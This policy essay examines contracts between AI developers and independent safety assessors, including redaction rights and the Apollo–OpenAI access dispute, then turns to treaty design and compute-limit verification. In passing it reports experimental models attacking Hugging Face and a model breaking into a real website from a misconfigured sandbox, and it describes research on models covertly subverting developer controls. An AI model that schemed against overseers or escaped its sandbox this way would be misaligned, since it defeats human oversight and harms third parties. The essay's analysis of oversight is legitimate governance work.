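Access to people is easier to lose. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired after the Hugging Face attack, warn the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly and that this weakens accountability to third parties. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the attack. The letter gives only their account, and it does not show that OpenAI fired anyone for helping an assessor. But employees who believe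 it did will be careful about what they tell the next assessor. If staff will meet an assessor only with a manager or lawyer in the room, the assessor should treat that as a refusal of access.

### Clearing the report for publication

A redaction right lets a developer remove material from an assessor's report before publication, while a veto lets the developer stop the whole report. The terms of 2025 and 2026 combined the two in different ways.

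| Arrangement | Could the developer stop publication? | What could it remove? | What could the assessor disclose about the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Yes, it had to approve in writing | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Little, because the contract's terms were confidential too |
| METR's pilot with four developers, February and March 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted removals only if it judged them highly relevant |
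| METR's review of 20 October 2026, under Anthropic's old terms | Yes | Any part | METR described the terms |
| METR at Anthropic under the terms of 15 October 2026 | No | Information in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | What access it had, and whether the removals were justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | For results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the limits meaningfully affected its conclusions |
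| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | For some findings from conversations with staff | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the limits affected its conclusions |

The early 2026 pilot improved on OpenAI's older contracts, and METR was candid about the pilot's weaknesses. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each approved which of their secrets could appear, but could not veto the report. Any of them could have left beforehand without explanation, so readers cannot know whether another company joined and then dropped out. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Those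 decisions may have been sound, but readers cannot check them.

A veto can do harm even if nobody uses it, because the public sees only the reviews that survive and cannot judge from those how often a company uses its veto. Anthropic's veto does not seem to have softened METR's October review of its account of misalignment risk. METR reported that Anthropic had removed nothing and that their exchanges had not changed its conclusions, and the review was fairly critical. METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but said this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards.

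Anthropic's October terms end this problem for METR but not for every evaluator. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, and only those at the first level need its approval to publish. Only METR has reached the third level, and Anthropic's other partners are still at an early stage with narrower rights.

The redaction right greatly affected what the public saw of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, published in November. METR reported that most of the evidence it had found most informative was missing from the public version. The public, as Brinsa puts it, "got the verdict without the evidence". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given the company's general reason for withholding evidence, which is that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic's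 solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic's reason is fair, especially for a study of how fast the company improves its models, because a competitor would learn a lot from its internal scores and forecasts. But the same figures determine whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, and Anthropic makes the final decision on what falls into a protected category. Readers have no choice but to trust METR. The ICRC asks for similar trust when it cites its confidential archives, although it has had more than a century to earn it.

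Somebody other than the developer should therefore read the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees the company but belongs to the same group, so its independence is limited. A regulator bound by secrecy would be a better reader.

The restriction on internal-only models is the most damaging item in the table. Experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Under Transluce's agreement, assessors who found the warning signs in such a model could tell the committee but could not publish the finding. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research's team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misquotation, but it also gives the company control over evidence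 from its own staff, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest.

A redaction right is failing when readers can still see the assessor's conclusions but can no longer tell why the assessor reached them. The assessor should mark each removal and state whether the removed text makes the danger look larger or smaller. METR did something close to this in October, when it wrote that material removed from Anthropic's public risk report made two risks look higher, and the company's monitoring look weaker, than the public text suggested.

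### The next contract and the next job

A developer can get rid of an inconvenient assessor by letting the contract expire, much as the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by refusing to fill vacancies. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations had affected its pilot. Transluce is writing its first report on OpenAI before the two have finalised the details of a deeper assessment, which Transluce expects in early 2027.

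Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models since August 2024, and 12 of them were for OpenAI, so Apollo has a lot to lose from a quarrel with OpenAI. It has still been willing to withhold its approval from a developer. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No later Anthropic model appears on its list, and an outsider cannot tell whether the two are connected. Appointing the assessor for a fixed term of several years, which the developer can end early only for a stated breach, would remove some of the doubt. If an assessor leaves after a critical report and neither side explains why, the safeguard has probably failed.

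An assessor's staff can also leave to work for a developer. Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either softened an assessment in the hope of a job, and developers need people who understand testing. But staff who remain at an assessor can see where their colleagues went and what those jobs pay.

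A developer could even buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is closer to a contractor, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, but a developer could also try to buy an organisation whose main job is to judge.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are the usual remedy. An assessor should have to disclose job talks and takeover offers as soon as they begin, because the temptation starts before anyone signs. If lead assessors regularly joined the companies they had just reviewed, that would show that the cooling-off period is too short or that nobody enforces it.

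### Apollo Research and OpenAI disagree about the mandate

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. On 16 November 2026 it announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says Apollo will assess models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

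Less than three weeks later, they were arguing about the scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating "the full scope of our assessment" as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

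Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and that this access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. The talks were still under way on 5 December.

Neither side has published the contract, but OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives some idea of what it promised. Apollo was to assess four claims in two stages:

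1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, monitoring records and researchers who could explain them. The promise of multiple models and checkpoints is hard to reconcile with one part of one model's training. The other claims are even harder to reconcile with it, because training data from a single model cannot show what models did during internal use.

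The context also favours Apollo. In the same announcement, OpenAI explicitly limited METR's first alignment assessment to its largest run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI evidently knew how to describe a scope of one run, but it did not describe Apollo's scope that way.

OpenAI's best answer relies on the words "selected" and "first stage". Apollo plans two reports, the first on training incentives, so starting with training would make sense. Chen spoke of "initial access", while Meinke spoke of the "full scope". Apollo complained too early if this narrow access is only a beginning, but if it is everything, OpenAI's announcement promised much more than Apollo is getting. The correspondence between OpenAI and Apollo would probably show which is true.

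Apollo also knew that the terms were weak. It had already said they did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked the necessary access. Apollo signed anyway, presumably because a limited look inside OpenAI was better than none and might lead to a longer one.

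The dispute is a case of self-interpretation in which OpenAI is interpreting its own judge's mandate. When a developer reads its own safety policy generously, an assessor can still read it differently. But if the developer also decides what the assessor may examine, it can prevent that disagreement from arising. OpenAI controls the accounts and the files, so its reading takes effect immediately, and every week of argument takes time away from a four-month project.

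Under Transluce's agreement, disagreements about access go to a contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee that will receive the unredacted report. None of them is independent of OpenAI. An outsider with the power to settle questions of scope within a few days could have decided the Apollo dispute based on the contract.

Apollo did have one protection that worked. It had kept the right to describe its limits, so the public learned of the problem in December rather than later, from a footnote in the final report. Chen's complaint about the disclosure shows why this right needs to be explicit, since an assessor hoping for a second contract might otherwise have kept quiet.

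### What to write into the contract

Developers have two serious objections to stronger terms. One is that every outsider with access gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive and describes both incidents as near misses. Outsiders can also cause accidents. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a testing firm, ran OpenAI's models in a misconfigured environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, and a model broke into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's.

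These incidents are a reason to control access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, under which researchers know the unreleased models they work on only by code names. Assessors can also work on the developer's machines in its building, so they don't need to take copies away, but the developer may then be able to see which files they open and learn what they suspect.

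The other objection is that publication gives away trade secrets or helps someone misuse a model. A confidential reader and delayed publication deal with much of this, although a delay means the public hears about a danger later. The terms below would burden developers, and some would burden assessors too. The numbers in them are starting points for negotiation.

| Contract term | What it costs |
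|---|---|
| A neutral body assigns the assessor from an accredited list. The developer gets two objections, with written reasons. | The developer may get people who need months to learn its systems. |
| All developers pay into a common fund, which pays a fixed fee. | Someone has to set the levy, and careful companies help to pay for inspecting careless ones. |
| A second team repeats a random fifth of the work. | More money and staff time, and another group with access to secrets. |
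| The contract lists the claims, models and training stages that the assessment covers. An outside referee settles disputes about scope within five working days. | The list goes out of date when the developer changes its plans, and an outsider can order it to open its systems. |
| The assessor may see everything except listed exclusions, and publishes a log of requests and refusals. | Security screening, separate hardware and supervision. Even the log may hint at unannounced projects. |
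| Employees may speak to the assessor alone, and the developer may not punish them for it. | Leaks become harder to trace, and an assessor may hear rumours as well as facts. |
| The developer has 30 days to request removals in agreed categories, but no veto. The referee decides what belongs in a category. | A wrong decision could expose a secret for good, and urgent findings need a faster route. |
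| The assessor marks every removal and explains its effect. A regulator receives the full text. | Marks can help rivals guess what is missing, and the regulator's copy is one more target for hackers. |
| The appointment lasts three years. Either side must publish its reasons for ending it early. | The developer may be stuck with a mediocre assessor. |
| For a year afterwards, assessors may not work for the developer, hold its shares or sell it their organisation. They disclose any approach at once. | Fewer skilled people will take the job, and those who do will want higher pay. |

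## Judging whether states kept commitments on AI

A court can hold an AI developer to a contract that names an outside party to settle disputes. A judge can rule on a dispute between governments only if they agree to it, and governments have not named a judge in their recent commitments to each other on frontier AI.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration doesn't specify who decides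 what is appropriate, so each developer decides for itself. A company that has never allowed independent evaluation could cite that as its existing practice.

Elsewhere in the text, the signatories commit to meeting safety standards set by national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". That sentence has no "where appropriate", so a critic could argue that it makes outside testing compulsory. A developer could reply that the specific clause about developers qualifies the general one, as lawyers often conclude when two clauses conflict. The national standards would settle the matter in a country that has them. The commitment on shutdown mechanisms is better drafted, because it requires them to work "during training and internal use", and a company therefore can't avoid it by arguing about the word "deployment".

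The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation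 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would carry out the oversight, and Guterres's term ends at the end of December.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, in separate statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". This difference is about as large as the one between the English and French texts of Resolution 242, which dates from 1967. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the statements probably mean the same thing today. But an American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could later say that the system involved was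 far from superintelligent.

Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped they would build a channel for risk warnings and compare rules for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). On 19 November the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as adding that "we didn't get into the definition".

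Bessent described an agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI in two different ways during one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human to be involved even when a drone chooses its route, while under the second a general could approve an operation and then let software pick every target. A judge would need one agreed wording before deciding whether either state had kept the commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

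### Designs for an agency or a treaty

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. In their short post, they did not say who would set the level or vote on a breach.

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a different design later that year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's own regulator enforces agreed standards. That regulator would interpret the rules in each case. Members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and might stop selling chips to those countries. Macron has made a similar proposal, telling the Barbados summit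 that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they get access to markets.

Other designs limit the computing power used in training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but leaves the agency that would enforce the cap to later negotiations. This is risky because if the first dispute arises before the agency exists, each government will know which kind of judge would suit it when they negotiate.

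The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be lethal by default, published a stricter draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twenty times as many.

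Even a numerical limit needs a definition of what to count, and other parts of the draft have no number. Article I forbids each party to "seek to develop" artificial superintelligence "by any means". A government whose laboratory is automating its own research could plausibly deny that the laboratory is seeking to develop superintelligence. The parties must also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent such development in countries outside the treaty. The drafters explain that the NPT's ban on helping others would be too weak, because one breakout anywhere could be fatal. But suppose one party sabotages a data centre in a country that never joined. If that party can decide for itself that the sabotage was reasonable, the others have promised not to impede it. The Security Council's members had the same problem with "serious consequences" in Resolution 1441, even though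 they had a body in which to argue about it.

The existing treaties offer drafters two ready-made procedures, which would produce quite different judges for a term like "training run".

| Decision | Copying IAEA safeguards | Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who says what the term means in a case | The board, after a report from the staff | The conference of all members, or its executive council |
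| How the technical limit changes | By amending the agreement, with the state's consent | Automatically, if the council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days; otherwise the conference votes |
| How members vote on a breach | Simple majority of the board | Consensus if possible, then two-thirds |
| How a dispute about meaning ends | Arbitration, except over the most serious findings | Negotiation, or the International Court of Justice if both states agree |

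The approach in the second column suits AI better, mostly because of the 90-day rule. If every government had to sign each change to a compute limit, the limit would be out of date before they had all signed.

### Was it training or inference?

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. A government accused of breaching a treaty that limits only training could therefore defend itself by claiming that it was running inference.

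In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans any "training run" above 10²⁴ operations. State A runs 10,000 AI chips continuously for 29 days. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. State B notices the electricity use and accuses A of illegal training. A replies that the chips were only running inference.

An inspector could collect several kinds of evidence:

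| Evidence | How it helps | How A could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | In a large training run, thousands of chips work and pause together, so power use swings in step | Smooth the load with batteries or dummy calculations |
| Traffic between chips | Training one model across a cluster usually needs heavy, constant exchange; inference can run in small separate groups | Use training methods that exchange less data |
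| Copies of the weights from different days | If they match, that model did not change | Put the changes in a small add-on, or keep some chips out of the sample |
| Job logs, partly rerun on a trusted machine | Matching results show that the logged work took place | Leave jobs out, unless the inspector checks that the logs account for all the chips' time |
| Private interviews with staff | Engineers know what the run was for | Frighten them |

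Yonadav Shavit worked out the third method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced them. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret cluster. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. They found that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the tools still had to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

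Suppose the tools exist and A hands over everything. The records show that a model with 100 billion parameters used 95 per cent of the computation to write answers to mathematics and programming problems, producing about 48 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Software graded the answers and kept fewer than 2 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent of the computation was used to train the model on the answers that were kept.

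Governments A and B agree on every entry in the logs but disagree on which operations count toward the limit. A counts only the part of the process that changed the weights, which comes to 5 × 10²³ operations, half the limit. B counts the whole process and gets ten times the limit.

Engineers do call the writing stage inference, so ordinary meaning favours A, but the treaty's purpose favours B because the 48 trillion tokens were meant to make the model more capable. B could also cite the EU's AI Act, whose preamble counts computation "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" and gives synthetic data generation as an example. The Act does not bind A, but it shows that other lawmakers saw the problem and chose the wider reading.

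B has the better case, although its reading could also cover ordinary services. A chatbot on the same model that produces a trillion tokens a day uses about 2 × 10²³ operations daily and would pass the limit in five days. If the company later trained on some of those conversations, B's method might count months of customer service as an illegal training run. The EU's word "intended" avoids that result, but then the inspector has to establish what the company intended. A drafter could instead count the writing stage whenever the same job also selects answers for training, which the logs would show. A company could evade that rule by splitting the job in two, so the rule would also have to cover linked jobs, and someone would have to decide which jobs count as linked.

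Even with perfect logs, two other questions would remain. The first is whether A can stay below the limit by stopping the process every two days and calling each stretch a separate run. The second is who is in breach if a company from a third country rented the chips. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct usually counts as the state's only if the state directs or controls it. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by requiring each member to prohibit its people and companies from doing what the member itself may not do, and an AI treaty would need the same clause.

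### How far the arms-control comparison holds

One reason to doubt the comparison with nuclear safeguards is that AI changes so quickly. For decades, the IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what took 8 × 10²⁴ when the treaty was signed, so the danger could grow even if every party obeyed the limit.

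In addition, private companies hold the evidence, and few governments could assess it. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. On a voting board, their delegates would have to rely on the staff or on a friendly government's opinion. The IAEA's members have a milder version of this problem.

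The most serious difference is timing. The IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant in 2005 and again in June 2025, but reported it to the Security Council more than four months after the first finding and almost fifteen months after the second. A's training run lasted 29 days, and its engineers could copy the finished model to another country in an afternoon. If MIRI is right that a single breakout could be fatal, a ruling made afterwards would have little value.

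Defenders of the comparison can use the chemical weapons treaty to answer much of this. Its inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial plants, under rules that let companies protect trade secrets, so private ownership does not by itself prevent inspection. Members can also update the treaty's lists of chemicals, as they did when they added the Novichok family of agents after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. That change took about twenty months from the first proposal, in October 2018, to entry into force. This is far too slow for AI, but the delay came from diplomacy and a fixed waiting period, and drafters can shorten both. Advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, which makes them easier to count than most ingredients of a chemical weapon.

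These differences would probably make a treaty with a fixed limit and a board that meets every few months unworkable. Inspection would still be possible, but power would shift from the board to the staff, who would need authority to stop a suspicious run before the board votes. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, halting A's cluster would cost about $480,000 a day, but a government would worry more that a rival could delay an important project with a false complaint. An order to stop a run should therefore lapse after perhaps ten days unless the board renews it.

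All of this depends on dangerous training requiring a large cluster. If better methods made it possible with a few hundred ordinary chips, inspectors would have little chance of finding it, whatever the treaty's terms.

### Scientists as interpreters

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could define technical terms. It has 40 members and presented a preliminary report in July, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres values the panel because it gives every country the same evidence to work from. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so any definition it published today would be persuasive at most, like an ICRC Commentary.

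A treaty could give the panel's definitions more force through the 90-day rule. The panel would publish its definitions of terms such as "training run" and "inference" once a year, and each would bind all parties unless one of them objected in time, in which case the members would vote. A's run would fall under the definition in force when it began. The panel should not decide whether A broke the rule, because governments would then pick its members for their likely votes.

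Whether the writing stage counts as training determines which companies may carry on and which must stop. Scientists can explain what the stage contributes to a model's abilities, but how much contribution the treaty should tolerate is a political choice. An expert panel may still make that choice while defining terms, and would then soon be accused of exceeding its mandate, as the ILO's experts were over the right to strike. Governments could protect themselves by approving the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel, but then any of them could hold up a definition it disliked.

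### The leading states' veto

A treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain. Both countries are used to having a veto in the Security Council, and neither is likely to let a majority of other countries decide what its laboratories may do. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Drafters could accept a veto but limit what it covers. Each of the two governments might be able to block a change to the compute limit, but not an inspection, the publication of the inspectors' factual findings or a ten-day halt. A government accused of a violation could also lose its vote in that case. The UN Charter already requires Security Council members to abstain in some disputes to which they are parties, but they have mostly ignored the rule, so the treaty would have to say that the chair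 does not count the vote. Inspectors and panel members should stay in office until someone replaces them. Otherwise, one government could empty the institution by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

None of these rules stops a government from leaving. The United States left the ABM Treaty on six months' notice, which is long enough to train several generations of models. A longer notice period would help only if inspections continued until it ended.

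Smaller countries have less to bargain with, but they are customers. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off a company's models in an emergency, and says this has to be "a condition of the sale". Such a clause would let Barbados act on its own judgment of the danger without first proving a breach. But Barbados would lose software that its own banks might depend on, while the company would lose one small customer. The company would have more reason to worry if forty governments had the same clause and had agreed when to use it.
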